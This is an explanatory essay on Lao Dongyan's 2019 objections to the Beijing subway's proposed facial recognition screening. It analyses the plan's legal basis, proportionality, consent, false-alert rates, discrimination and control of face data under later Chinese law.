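# Lao Dongyan's 2019 essay against facial recognition screening in the Beijing subway

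## The plan to sort subway passengers by face, and Lao's reply

On 29 October 2019 Zhan Minghui, the director of the Beijing Rail Traffic Control Center, told a transport forum in Beijing that the city's subway would use facial recognition, software that matches faces on camera to stored images, at its security checks. Under his plan, face scans would sort passengers into groups as they came in, and guards would check some groups more closely than others. Two days later Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an essay against the plan on the Chinese social media app WeChat. She argued that it lacked legal justification and asked the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body of China's national legislature, to review it.

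In a January 2022 post, Lao wrote that the authorities had shelved the plan after public opposition but had since quietly introduced face recognition at five stations. CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, summarised the post in English.

### How the system was to work

Everyone who enters a Beijing subway station must pass a security check of their bags and bodies. *Beijing's subway system will use facial recognition to single out people*, in the South China Morning Post, compares the screening to an airport's. At rush hour the queues are long, and commuters argue with the staff. On the Sunday before the forum, the Ministry of Transport published a rule that subway stations should cut duplicate checks and move people through faster, as Xin reported in *Facial recognition tech to be applied at subways* (2019). Xin's short account of the rule does not mention facial recognition.

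Zhan's speech was about coping with crowds. Besides running the control centre, Zhan was deputy general manager of Beijing Infrastructure Investment, the company that financed subway construction.

Under the plan Zhan described, the subway would first draw up a standard for classifying passengers and build a corresponding database of faces, according to Global Times' *Beijing Subway to use facial recognition technology to speed up security checks* (2019). A station camera connected to online databases would scan each person coming in for a match. The software would then assign the passenger to a group and notify the guards, who would apply the check meant for that group. If the scan returned what English-language reports called "abnormal feedback", the guards would take further measures. Passengers who aroused no suspicion would get through quickly, and the guards would have less to do.

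Besides the cameras, Zhan wanted two things that don't depend on knowing who a passenger is. One was inspection machines with several channels, since a single machine can handle only so many people. The other was a database of forbidden items to help the screening staff.

Identifying a passenger at a station entrance is harder for the software than checking a hotel guest's face against the photograph on one identity card, because it would have to search a whole database for a match. A passenger with no match would walk through if the database lists people to stop, but would get the ordinary check or a stricter one if it lists approved people. The phrase "abnormal feedback" suggests a list of people to stop, but officials at the forum also spoke of a white list of approved passengers who may use a faster channel. It is unclear from the reports how the two lists would work together.

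Officials justified the plan by the number of passengers. According to China Daily's *Beijing subway to use facial recognition technology* (2019), the network had 394 stations and 678 kilometres of line in October 2019 and carried 12.3 million passengers on an average workday. Another 370 kilometres were under construction, and officials expected about 17 million passengers a day by 2022, a rise of nearly 40 per cent. Chinascope's *Beijing's Subway System to Use Facial Recognition for Security Checks*, a summary of a Central News Agency report, gives a lower daily average of 10.54 million. The two averages are closer than they look, because the lower one is roughly the 2018 total of 3.85 billion trips divided by 365, which includes weekends and holidays. Both count trips rather than separate people, and someone who commutes both ways goes through the check twice.

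It is less clear whether the checks were the main cause of the crowding. According to Inquirer's *Beijing subways to get bio-ID system*, Liu Xiaoming, a vice-minister of transport, had told a news conference that 96 Beijing stations, about a quarter of the total, limited entry at peak hours. Liu attributed this to small stations and difficult transfers. Xie Zhengguang, the general manager of the Beijing Subway Operation Company, made much the same point at the forum where Zhan spoke. Xin quotes him on cramped platforms and the need to shorten the time trains stand in stations. A faster check at the door fixes neither problem and could put people onto a full platform sooner.

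Zhan did not estimate in any of these reports how much time a face scan would save. The closest figure comes from a Global Times photo caption about a station in Guangzhou, where passengers who had uploaded their photographs and personal details beforehand got through the security door in five seconds. The caption does not give the time for an ordinary check at the same station, so it is hard to know how much time the scan saved.

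Hong Kong Free Press pointed out that Zhan gave no timetable and did not explain the criteria for sorting people or what might trigger the abnormal feedback. Radio Free Asia's *Beijing Metro to Begin Security 'Sorting' Based on Facial Recognition* reports that Zhan said research had already established the criteria and the databases. Chinascope and Global Times both put that work in the future, which fits better with a speech in which Zhan named no criteria.

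Asia Times, citing Beijing newspapers, reported that the subway would sort passengers by criminal record and would develop the system with Hikvision, a large Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Other accounts of the forum include neither detail, so both are best treated as unconfirmed. Li Wei, a rights activist in Beijing, told Radio Free Asia that only the police could set the sorting criteria, since they direct the subway's security staff. Li did not expect to be on the white list. Li was also guessing, though as an activist Li had reason to think about the question.

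### The white list and the passenger credit system

The most widely noticed part of the plan was the idea that passengers' past behaviour on the subway might decide which queue they joined. English-language reports disagree about who proposed it. Hong Kong Free Press attributes both the white list and a "passenger credit system" to Zhan, while Sixth Tone's *Facial Recognition To Sort Beijing Subway Passengers for Screening* (2019) credits Xie. Both outlets relied on Beijing Youth Daily, so at least one of them probably misread it. Xie is the more likely source, because Radio Free Asia and Global Times, which drew on Beijing News for Xie's remarks, both report Xie discussing the credit system.

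It matters which official said what, because the two worked for different bodies and, on this reading, wanted different things. Zhan spoke about security and speed, while Xie, according to Global Times, described the measure as a way to strengthen the passenger credit system and punish dishonest behaviour more heavily. A record of bad manners is poor evidence that someone is carrying a knife, and a scheme that serves both purposes is harder to justify on either ground.

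The passenger credit system is a record of conduct on the subway, used to reward or penalise passengers. It already existed in some form by May 2019, when the Beijing subway said that it had started "deducting credit points" from passengers who ate in the carriages. Xie's proposal would have added a reward, access to a fast channel, but reports differ on who would qualify. Sixth Tone reported that passengers would need a sufficiently high credit score, while Radio Free Asia reported that they would need to have no adverse history. Requiring only a clean record would put nearly everybody on the white list and leave the slow queue for the few with an adverse history, whereas requiring a high score might make the slow queue the normal way in.

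The evidence does not link the plan to a single national score for every citizen, which is how people often picture China's "social credit system". Sixth Tone first reported that the subway would screen passengers by their social credit scores, then clarified that little was known about the passenger score but that it appeared to be separate from any wider system. Chinascope's statement that the white list would let the company enforce the social credit system goes further than the reported remarks.

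The white list may also have been linked to "joint punishment", a nationwide arrangement in which government departments and state-run bodies share data about wrongdoers and penalise them across different areas of life. Someone who fails to comply with a court judgment, for example, may be unable to buy a plane ticket. That penalty follows from a particular act and does not require a total score. Radio Free Asia reported that Xie connected the white list with this arrangement. Xie might have meant that the subway would pass its offenders' names to other bodies, or that people in trouble elsewhere would lose the fast channel on the subway. Either would go well beyond a fine for eating on a train, but it is unclear from the reported remarks which Xie meant.

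### Lao Dongyan and her essay

According to China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan*, Lao was born in 1974, earned her doctorate in law at Peking University in 2004 before joining Tsinghua, and has done research in Germany, the United States and Japan. She works on Chinese and comparative criminal law. The University of Toronto's *Dongyan Lao* lists four books and more than ninety articles, and describes her as a leading scholar of criminal law in the "risk society", a sociologists' term for a society preoccupied with dangers created by its own development. Lawyers in that field ask how far a state may act against people who have not yet harmed anyone, and a security check that depends on how suspicious a passenger seems raises the same question.

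In a December 2020 interview, Lao said that she began to notice the spread of facial recognition in 2019, when the coffee machine at her school started offering discounts to people who paid with facial data. Her law journal article *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (Lao, 2022) analysed the judgments in what became known as China's first facial recognition case.

Lao posted the essay on her public WeChat account on 31 October 2019. It is about 2,900 words long by CCAS's count. Reading the China Dream, a website that translates the work of Chinese intellectuals, describes it as a WeChat post giving her personal and professional opinion, not a scholarly article.

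Lao begins with the news and her first reaction, "This is crazy." The passage appears in English in Asia Times' *China's academics tackle the Big Brother state* (2019). She lists the checks she already faces in daily life: an identity card to enter and leave the university campus and to collect her mail, a face scan at a hotel, and a security check on the subway. Then she asks where it will end, and whether the next step is to put face recognition machines on every road to stop, question and search pedestrians at any time. Her opening sentence addresses Zhan's part of the announcement, the screening of passengers for efficiency, and does not mention Xie's credit system.

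The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) lists Lao's four main objections to the plan. She doubted that the authorities could protect sensitive personal information, and she objected that the public had not been consulted. She also criticized the lack of openness about how the screening would work, and feared it would lead to discrimination. Finally, she found the evidence weak that facial recognition makes transport more efficient, which was the official argument for the plan.

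Lao also answers an imagined reader who says that she is overthinking the matter and should thank the government, as a father figure, for its protection. She replies, "forgive me, but I cannot accept this type of kindness", a line that Torkington (2019) quotes in *Four short links*. In the order that CCAS follows, she then turns to who controls personal data in China and how they might misuse it, and also objects to compulsory face checks at airports and hotels.

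Towards the end, Lao returns to the subway's security checks. Staff first inspected belongings, then bodies, and now the operator wants to scan faces. Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor's social media denunciation of facial recognition* reprints excerpts in which she asks whether genetic or fingerprint recognition will come in a few years, and worries that public transport may become a privilege for some members of society. She calls the pursuit of security "hysterical" and says it has produced suppression and panic. She then returns to a formal tone and closes by asking the NPC Standing Committee to review the legitimacy of the subway's measure and to consider legislation against the arbitrary use of facial recognition.

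Most readers outside China know the essay through a translation by Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford. It appeared in his newsletter, ChinAI, as "The Hidden Worries of Facial Recognition Technology" by 10 December 2019, when Torkington linked to it. Reading the China Dream published a second English translation in March 2020, with "Dangers" instead of "Worries" in the title.

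In Ding's translation, Lao asks for a review of the use of facial recognition for "security screening". CCAS summarizes the same request using the phrase "classified security checks", where "classified" evidently means divided into classes, not secret. Under the CCAS wording, her request covers the sorting of passengers as well as the cameras.

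## Legal authority and proportionality

Lao objected that nobody with the power to authorise the plan had done so, and that it went too far. Lawyers treat these as separate objections. Legality requires a public measure to be authorised by law and adopted by a body with the power to adopt it. Proportionality requires a measure to serve a legitimate aim, be suited to it, restrict rights no more than needed, and do no more harm than good. If a legislature ordered strip searches of every passenger, the searches would have a legal basis but still be excessive. A station manager who took down the name of every tenth passenger might have no authority to do so, even though the measure would be fairly mild.

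In 2020 a British court treated legal authority and proportionality as separate questions. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, had objected to South Wales Police scanning faces in public. The Court of Appeal in London found that the force lacked a sufficient legal basis, because its rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras, but it rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. Weng Yihong's *面部自動辨識監控系統與個資保護問題研究* (2022), a Taiwanese law article that starts from the Bridges case, argues that people should keep some expectation of privacy in public places. British law does not apply in Beijing, but Zhan's plan had a similar gap, since Zhan named no criteria for sorting passengers.

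### The legality argument

Lao's argument on legality runs roughly as follows:

1. The law protects a person's privacy, property and freedoms, so people may oppose any organisation's "arbitrary access" to their biometric data, such as a face template.
2. An organisation that wants to collect face data therefore needs a legal basis, and has to put its plan through a public procedure.
3. The transit authorities announced their plan without consulting the public.
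4. The NPC Standing Committee should therefore review the measure and consider legislation on facial recognition.

Asia Times directly quotes Lao's claim about rights, and The China Project lists the lack of consultation among her concerns. The argument that protecting these rights requires a legal basis and a public procedure is a reconstruction, though the word "arbitrary" suggests it.

Lao names no statute in the passages that Asia Times and Boing Boing reprint, and CCAS mentions none in its summary. She writes about legal protection in general terms, which is unsurprising in a WeChat post.

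The argument also has a weakness, because a lack of consultation doesn't show a lack of authority. An operator with a clear mandate could skip the consultation and still act within its powers, and holding hearings wouldn't give a mandate to an operator that lacked one.

Chinese law in 2019 gave the consultation objection only partial support. Under a State Council regulation on major administrative decisions, in force since September 2019, local governments had to seek the public's views on important measures in public services and social management. But the regulation covers only government decisions, and each government can list which of its decisions count as major. A plan from a rail control centre might not have made the list. The Price Law requires a hearing before a government sets the price of an important public utility. It is odd that a fare rise needs a hearing when a database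 of passengers' faces might not. Lao's objection is stronger as a complaint about this inconsistency than as a claim that someone broke a rule.

### The rules in force in 2019

Lao's claim that the law protects face data was well founded. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, lists biometric data as personal information. It allows network operators to collect such information only where doing so is lawful, proper and necessary, but it does not settle who may scan faces in a subway station.

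The best legal answer to Lao is probably the Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since January 2016, which requires managers of urban rail stations to carry out security checks on the people, goods and vehicles that enter. A defender of the plan could argue that a camera is one way of checking a person, but the power to check someone for a knife does not obviously include the power to identify them, compare them with a database and use the result to decide how closely to search them. The law also requires managers to follow the applicable rules for these checks, so the details of those rules matter.

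Beijing's police and transport commission issued trial operating rules for subway security screening in 2010. The rules define a security check as a professional inspection of the articles that people carry into a station. The operator inspects these articles, while the police question and search people they suspect of an offence. The listed equipment includes X-ray machines, detectors for liquids, explosives and metal, and "other" special screening equipment. This last category might cover cameras, but nothing in the rules provides for identifying passengers.

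By that definition, a scan that identifies everyone at the entrance is not a security check, and an operator who ran one would be doing something closer to police work.

The 2010 rules do contain a simple form of passenger sorting. A staff member stands about a metre in front of the X-ray machine and watches passengers' expressions and movements. If something looks suspicious, they signal to the colleague at the screen to examine the bag more carefully. The guard reacts to what a passenger does at the checkpoint, and the rules don't require any record of who the passenger was. A face database would bring in the passenger's past, which weakens the argument defenders of the plan could make that the software would do the same job with less guesswork.

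So the legality argument mostly succeeds against the plan as Zhan announced it. It would have been weaker against a system run by the police, who have wider powers, although a power to question suspects doesn't easily cover scanning passengers on 12 million trips a day. The argument also depends on the 2010 definition, which the two city departments that wrote it could have changed to include faces without making the plan any less intrusive.

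### The request to the NPC Standing Committee

Lao's requests for a review and for new legislation would both go to the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China’s National Legislature and Its “Invisible Legislators”* (Fan, Wei and Hu, 2018) describes the commission as having duties throughout lawmaking and a role in enforcing the constitution.

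The request for a review had a problem, because there was hardly anything to review. Under the Legislation Law, citizens may suggest that the Standing Committee review a regulation they think conflicts with the constitution or a statute, but Zhan had only given a speech. The Legislative Affairs Commission's annual report on this work, *关于2025年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025), gives an idea of the documents the system handles. Government bodies and courts filed 2,309 documents in 2025, including 1,976 ordinary local regulations from provinces and cities, 50 State Council regulations and 18 judicial interpretations. An operator's plan fits none of the categories. The commission is now pushing to bring all administrative rule-making documents into the review system, so a text like the 2010 screening rules is more likely to receive scrutiny today than in 2019, though probably at a lower level than the national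 legislature.

A public request can still work without a formal ruling. In 2003, after a young man named Sun Zhigang died in custody, three legal scholars asked the Standing Committee to review the rules that let police detain migrants without papers. The State Council repealed the rules about a month later, and the committee never ruled on them. Those scholars had a specific regulation to challenge, and a death had already outraged the public. Lao had neither advantage, so her call for legislation is the more practical half of the request.

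### Later law on cameras in public places

China later passed the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Article 26 allows image-collection and identification equipment in public places only where it is necessary for public security. The installer must follow state rules and put up clear signs. The images and identity data may be used only for public security unless the individual separately consents.

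Some justifications for the subway plan fit Article 26 much better than others. Using cameras to find people wanted for violent crimes would have a good chance of meeting its requirements. Shorter queues are a convenience, and they count as public security only if the crowding is dangerous. A fast channel for passengers with good conduct records would almost certainly need separate consent, because rewarding conduct such as not eating on trains has little to do with public security.

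The national measures on facial recognition, issued by the cyberspace regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect in June 2025. They repeat the public security condition and add that the installer must set the area of collection reasonably. Article 5, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires whoever processes the data to tell people beforehand who is collecting it, for what purpose, how and for how long. The notice must also explain why the processing is necessary and how it may affect people's rights. A vague sign may not be enough. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* describes a case in which the authorities found against a property company partly because the signs about its cameras did not clearly state the true purpose, method and scope.

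How much this restrains a subway depends on how readily officials accept "security" as a justification. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argues in *人脸识别技术应用的利益权衡与合法性认定* (2024) that a public security purpose does not automatically make facial recognition in a public place lawful. Zhao wants each case decided by weighing the interests of the individual, the industry, the user of the technology and the wider public. But Sixth Tone reports that, in practice, China's restrictions on the technology rarely apply to the public security apparatus.

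The later law therefore supports Lao's view that scanning faces in public needs its own rules, but it also weakens her legality argument against any new version of the plan. An operator can now cite a statute that permits cameras for public security. The remaining question is whether the cameras are necessary, which is a matter of proportionality.

### Testing the plan for proportionality

Most of Lao's objections fit under one of the four steps of proportionality, though she does not go through those steps in the published English excerpts.

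Lao objects least to the aim of protecting passengers. Subways are crowded and hard to guard, and attackers have targeted them before, in Tokyo in 1995 and London in 2005. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming, in south-west China, striking in the square and the ticket hall. That attack also gives the authorities a security reason to care about queues, because people waiting outside a checkpoint are more exposed than passengers who have passed through it. When Lao calls the pursuit of security "hysterical", she is objecting to how far the authorities take it, which doesn't show that the aim is illegitimate.

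The plan's suitability is harder to establish, because a camera recognises people but, unlike an X-ray machine, doesn't find weapons. The scan helps only if a dangerous person is already in the database. A white list could even make matters worse, because a would-be attacker could ride the subway a few times, learn that the scan gives them access to the fast channel, and then bring a weapon. Random extra checks in the fast channel would reduce that risk but slow passengers down somewhat.

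Lao thought the evidence on speed was insufficient, and figures from other cities do little to answer her. The China Project's *Guangzhou Subway considering facial recognition for security checks* describes a test video in which two people pass through a face-scan security gate in nine seconds, or about 13 people a minute. Ordinary fare gates with facial recognition in Jinan, in eastern China, can admit 30 to 40 people a minute, according to NFC World's *Jinan City metro installs face recognition at fare gates*. Neither figure comes with a comparison to an ordinary bag check. The gap between them suggests that recognising the face is the quick part of a face-scan security check.

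If sorting passengers saves time, it will mostly be because guards search fewer people, and this is the strongest reply to Lao. Global Times contrasted the plan with the existing "one-size-fits-all" check, and most passengers might prefer a brief face scan to a daily bag search. The idea still has official backers. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A New Mode for Efficient and Precise Security Screening*, propose using big data to make subway screening more precise, for both safety and convenience. Three of the four researchers work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

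The plan's greatest weakness is that searches could be reduced without facial recognition. Guards could search a random share of passengers, which would shorten the queue without identifying anybody. The 2010 rules already direct staff to open extra lanes for manual checks, lay out a winding queue and limit the number of people coming in when a checkpoint becomes crowded. Zhan's own proposal for machines with several channels would also help. A defender of the plan would have to show that these measures leave a serious risk or delay that face scans would remove, and nobody at the forum is reported to have done so. A voluntary facial recognition lane would also be less intrusive than scanning everyone. Inquirer's *In China, facial recognition triggers nationwide debate* (2019) reported that subway passengers in Zhengzhou could use facial recognition if they linked their payment accounts to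 an app.

The last step weighs the measure's benefits against its harms. In a later article on the safari park case, Lao treats the central issue as how the law should distribute the benefits and risks of a technology. In the subway, nearly everyone might save a few seconds, but the system would process everyone's face, and its mistakes would harm a small number of people.

### How many people would the system wrongly flag?

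The following calculation is an illustration, and is not Lao's. Intelligent Transport's *Beijing subway to use facial recognition for security checks* (2019) gives the weekday total as about 12.3 million passengers. Suppose that each counts as one entry and that the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them. That makes 12,300,000 × 0.001 = 12,300 false alerts a day, or about 31 at each of the 394 stations. Other rates give very different results:

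| False-alert rate | False alerts a day | Average per station |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 123,000 | 312 |
| 0.1% | 12,300 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 1,230 | 3 |
| One in a million | 12 | 0.03 |

The totals may be too high because Chinese metro statistics commonly count a change of line as another trip, even though a passenger who changes lines enters the system only once.

The lowest rate is NFC World's figure for Jinan's fare gates, where the error rate "is said to be" one in a million. That figure can't be carried over to a watch list, because the software compares each passenger with every face on the list. If the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison and the list has 10,000 faces, each passenger has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one false match. That puts the total back above 120,000 a day. (This treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not for real faces.)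 Operators can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more of the people on the list.

Most alerts would probably be wrong even with a good system. If ten dangerous people on the list entered the subway each day and the software caught all ten, a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean that only about one alert in 1,200 was correct. Guards who see that many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

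None of this proves that the system would be slow. Suppose, using invented timings, that a false alert delays a passenger by two minutes and the scan saves every other passenger one second. At a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent, the alerts would take up about 410 hours a day across the network, while the scan would save about 3,400 hours. The scan would lose time overall only if the rate rose above roughly 0.8 per cent. A single stopped passenger can hold up a whole lane, but false alerts alone are not enough to support Lao's doubt about efficiency, which needs evidence from actual stations. False alerts matter more when weighing the system's harms against its benefits, since 12,300 people a day would face extra suspicion without cause.

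### From bags to bodies to faces

Lao's broadest objection is that the checks keep expanding and might one day include genes. The 2010 rules lend some support to the early part of her history, since they cover only articles, whereas by 2019 the checks also covered bodies.

The warning is weak as a prediction about genetic testing, though Lao claims only that genetic or fingerprint checks are possible. A genetic test needs a sample and takes far too long for a station entrance, and two past extensions don't show that another must come. Defenders of the plan can also argue that it reverses the trend for most passengers, who would go through fewer searches than before.

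Lao does, however, identify a reason why the checks might keep growing. No check removes all risk, so "security" can justify another one however many are already in place. That is why her question "where will it end?" matters more than her guess about genes. It is best read as a demand for a stopping rule, under which the authorities would say what level of safety is enough and what they would refuse to do to passengers to exceed it. Her own answer, "it is time to say enough on security issues", expresses this demand but does not propose a rule.

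Proportionality requires the authorities to justify each new check by what it adds. But if reviewers look at each check on its own, a series of small additions can all pass and leave passengers under far more surveillance than anyone would have approved at the start. A review that took Lao's point seriously would have to weigh the face scan together with the bag search, the body search and the identity checks she already faced on campus and in hotels.

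## Consent, discrimination and control of face data

Lao thought passengers should be able to refuse a face scan even if they let guards search their bags every morning. In the translation that Asia Times quotes, she says that the legal protection of individual rights gives each person "space for self-government", which others may not invade. Boing Boing lists the lack of meaningful consent among her reasons for opposing the plan. In legal terms, people give informed consent when they agree freely, know who is collecting which data and why, and can refuse.

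### Does entering a station count as agreement?

If the operator put up a sign saying that passengers agree to a face scan by entering, a visitor who could just as easily take a taxi might have no complaint. The South China Morning Post interviewed a commuter who travels two hours a day and spends at least ten minutes a day getting through security. If that commuter could refuse the scan only by changing jobs or moving home, their consent would not be free. Other transport might not remain an alternative for long, since Comparitech, a cybersecurity company cited by Asia Times, reported that Beijing hoped to extend the system to buses and taxis.

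The commuter wouldn't know enough to give informed consent either, because Zhan named no criteria for sorting passengers. A better sign could fix that, but anyone who objects would still need an entrance without a camera. As the University of Hong Kong's *Facial Recognition* points out, the device captures the face of anyone who appears in front of it, whether or not they consent.

Lao seems to have considered a voluntary lane and rejected it. *Five Common Misconceptions About Facial Recognition* (Adrian, 2026) appears to be an English version of another essay by her. It was posted on a circuit-board supplier's website and does not identify the original, so its wording may be unreliable. In it, Lao argues that many people would probably decline the scan if they fully understood the risks, and that crowded Chinese stations cannot practically run two kinds of security channel. The first point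 suggests that fewer people would use the lane, but that is no reason not to offer one. The operator would find it hard to use the second argument, because sorting passengers requires separate channels anyway.

A defender of the plan can accept these objections and still argue that security screening has never depended on consent. Guards X-ray bags without asking passengers to agree, and a check that an attacker could decline would be useless. Even people who worry about facial recognition may accept this. Zhang Yiqun, a Beijing resident, was uneasy about scanners spreading to subway entrances, housing compounds and hotels, but told Cao (2021), in *Focus tightens on facial recognition*, that he would accept face collection for national and public security.

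The defender is right that screening can be compulsory, and Lao's wording allows it, since she claims a right to oppose only "arbitrary" access. But if passengers must submit because of a public duty, someone must show that the duty includes identifying them. That is a question of legal authority, and the 2019 plan's legal authority was weak.

### What later law requires

Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives seven grounds for processing personal information. Consent is one of them, but an organisation can process the information without consent if it must do so to carry out a statutory duty. Article 28 treats biometric data as sensitive information, which an organisation may process only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and under strict protection.

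Article 29 also requires "separate consent" for processing sensitive information, meaning agreement to that particular use and not just to a long set of general terms. On the common reading, this applies only when the organisation relies on consent. A subway operator with a clear statutory duty to scan faces could therefore do so without separate consent, but it would still have to meet the necessity test in Article 28.

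The 2025 measures on facial recognition address the commuter's problem more directly. An organisation may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method can achieve the same purpose. It must offer people who refuse a "reasonable and convenient" alternative, unless other state rules apply. This suits a gate where passengers prove who they are, but it is less clear how it would apply to cameras that search a crowd for matches, since an ordinary bag check doesn't verify anybody's identity. An operator might claim to comply by keeping the ordinary lane open. Compliance would then depend largely on whether a ten-minute queue counts as convenient when the scan takes five seconds.

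### The Guo Bing case

Lao developed her view of consent in a 2022 article on Guo Bing, a university lecturer. Guo sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou on 28 October 2019, the day before Zhan's speech. By Lao's account, he had paid 1,360 yuan that April for a two-person annual card and given the park his and his wife's names, identity card numbers, photographs and fingerprints. In July the park texted its cardholders to activate facial recognition. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and told those who had not registered their faces that they could not enter normally. Guo told a newspaper that he was suing to fight the abuse of facial recognition, not for compensation.

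The district court awarded Guo 1,038 yuan: 678 yuan for the lost value of his contract and 360 yuan for travel. It also ordered the park to delete his facial data, including the photograph. Both sides appealed. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld those orders and told the park to delete his fingerprints too, but it rejected his other claims. The provincial high court then refused a retrial. Guo did not get the ruling he most wanted, that the park's demands for fingerprints and facial data were invalid.

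Lao accuses the courts of mistaking cooperation for consent. They reasoned that the park had clearly posted a notice about fingerprints, and that Guo had provided his and used them to enter several times. Lao replies that the notice did not warn of any risks and left out much of what the national standard on personal information called for, such as how long the park would store the data and whether it would share them. A sign at a subway entrance would have the same problem, no matter how often a commuter walked past it.

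The courts also thought Guo still had a choice because he could buy single-entry tickets for 220 yuan. If each ticket admits one person, a couple would have spent more than the price of the annual card by their fourth visit. Lao argues that a real alternative has to give the customer a comparable service, and the park could have provided one by having staff check cardholders' identity documents. By that standard, a taxi is not a real alternative for a long-distance commuter, but an ordinary security lane might be.

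Lao also argues that a customer's consent does not satisfy the separate rule that data collection must be lawful, proper and necessary. Under the national standard, data are necessary only if the service cannot work without them. The park could admit its cardholders without scanning their faces, and she thinks slightly faster entry does not justify the risk of leaks and misuse.

In the passages quoted from her 2019 essay, Lao stressed the individual's right to say no. By 2022 she was calling the protection that consent gives "meagre" and warning against exaggerating its importance. Her later position serves commuters better, because they keep some protection even after tapping "agree". It also puts more of the burden on the organisation. The courts had expected Guo to show that the park mishandled his data, whereas Lao says the park should have had to prove that it stored the data safely.

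Lao believes that courts should use hard cases to develop the law, which is a lot to ask of a civil court. The judges found that the facial recognition notice had never become part of Guo's contract, which gave them a conventional reason not to rule on its validity for everyone else. A judge could share Lao's understanding of consent and still leave the general rule to the legislature, as she had proposed for the subway question in 2019.

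### Who gets searched

The China Project lists Lao's fear of discrimination together with her complaint about the lack of transparency, and it makes sense to treat them as one argument. Sorting passengers requires criteria, and the public did not know what those would be. A passenger whom guards stopped every morning would have no way to tell whether the software had confused them with someone else, found an old offence or flagged something else in their record, so they could hardly contest the reason for the stops.

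An attacker who knew the criteria could try to avoid matching them, which is a reason for some secrecy. That may justify hiding the names on a watch list, but it doesn't justify hiding the broad categories or refusing to let people complain about a mistake. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law now requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and lets people demand an explanation when such a decision has a major effect on them. The operator might argue that a longer queue isn't a major effect, but that argument is weaker when someone is delayed every day rather than once.

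A face-scanning system can discriminate in two ways. The people who run it may decide to treat a group differently, such as by sending everyone from a certain region to the slow lane. The software may also make more mistakes with some faces than with others, even if the operators intend to treat everyone alike. In tests published in December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false match rates often differed tenfold or more between demographic groups. Some software developed in China did comparatively well on East Asian faces, so results from American products would be a poor guide to errors in Beijing.

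Lao's concern is discrimination built into the screening. She asks whether the authorities will end up detaining people "considered to be dangerous to safety", which raises the question of who decides that someone is dangerous. Her 2022 article also lists discriminatory use among the social risks of facial recognition. The published excerpts from the 2019 essay don't mention unequal error rates. More accurate software would reduce errors but make a discriminatory rule easier to enforce.

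In Adrian's version of her other essay, Lao names race, gender, ethnicity, region and occupation as possible grounds for discrimination. She adds that studies have shown faces can reveal sexual orientation. The best-known such study used photographs people had chosen for dating profiles, where grooming and pose may give clues that a face alone does not. Her argument against sorting passengers doesn't depend on this claim, because officials could discriminate using the records attached to a person's name.

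Lao goes further and suggests that public transport may become "a privilege, available to only some members of society". The plan Zhan announced would not have banned anyone from the subway, so Lao feared where the system might lead. The white list makes her fear understandable, because an operator that approves passengers for a fast channel can also withdraw its approval.

One defence of screening by risk is that it would spare most people. The commuter who loses ten minutes a day asked the South China Morning Post what the point was of wasting so many people's time, and searching only a few passengers would address that complaint. But the searches could fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who commutes on 250 days a year enters the subway about 500 times. If guards searched a random 1 per cent of passengers, that person could expect about five searches a year. If the software always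 selected the same 1 per cent, the total number of searches would be the same, but most commuters would have none and a few would have 500. That is defensible only if the criteria identify dangerous people, and outsiders had no way to check whether they did.

### Who controls the data

In the translation that CCAS gives, Lao says that the government also controls any personal data held by a company or other institution in China. She argues that because particular people run the government, a few of them control everyone's data in practice. These people are "obviously not God". They have selfish desires and weaknesses, and the rest of the public cannot know what they will do with the information. In a further passage, translated by China Digital Times, she asks how much data they hold and why they want it, and says that such questions send chills down her spine.

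The first step is too strong if it means that officials can look at every company's files whenever they like, because companies store data in different systems and an official may have to ask for it. It is more convincing as a claim that the government can obtain the data if it wants to, since Chinese law requires network operators to assist the police and state security bodies. The step hardly matters for the subway, whose operator is state-owned, but it matters more for the hotel or the coffee machine, where customers may think that their data will stay with the business.

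Subway cameras would give the police a record of where people had been, which the identity card photographs they already hold for nearly every adult in China can't provide by themselves. In Adrian's version of her other essay, Lao explains that cameras combined with facial recognition can trace a person's daily movements and identify relatives and frequent contacts.

Lao also worries about leaks, since people can change a stolen password but not their face. Adrian's version mentions a Chinese company that left a database with 2.56 million people's records open without a password, and an online seller offering 170,000 items of face data. Carelessness may explain many such cases. The South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition data leaks are rampant in China* attributes leaks to wrongly configured databases and overworked, poorly trained technical staff. According to Davies's *Losing Face*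 (2021), Lao also thinks that those who collect the data have too little incentive to protect them. When her housing compound in Beijing decided to install facial recognition, she raised concerns about data security in the residents' group chat and sent legal letters to the property managers and the neighbourhood committee.

Lao fears abuse by public authorities more than theft. A criminal with her face data might empty her bank account, but she could report the crime and has some idea of what she stands to lose. If officials misuse the data, she writes in the passage that Boing Boing reprints, she has no idea what she and her family could lose. Her list includes property, reputation, freedom, health and life. She doesn't estimate how likely this is, and her argument doesn't establish that officials would misuse the subway's records. Her concern is that the possible harm has no obvious limit,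 and that the victim might have to seek help from the same authorities that caused it.

Lao returns to this concern with power in her 2022 article, where she argues that technology is not neutral. Developers build their own aims and compromises into it, while the people who will live with it usually have no say. She calls it misleading to compare facial recognition, as its defenders often do, to a kitchen knife that is good or bad depending on who holds it. In her account, facial recognition spread quickly because companies profited from it and the government gained control and administrative efficiency.

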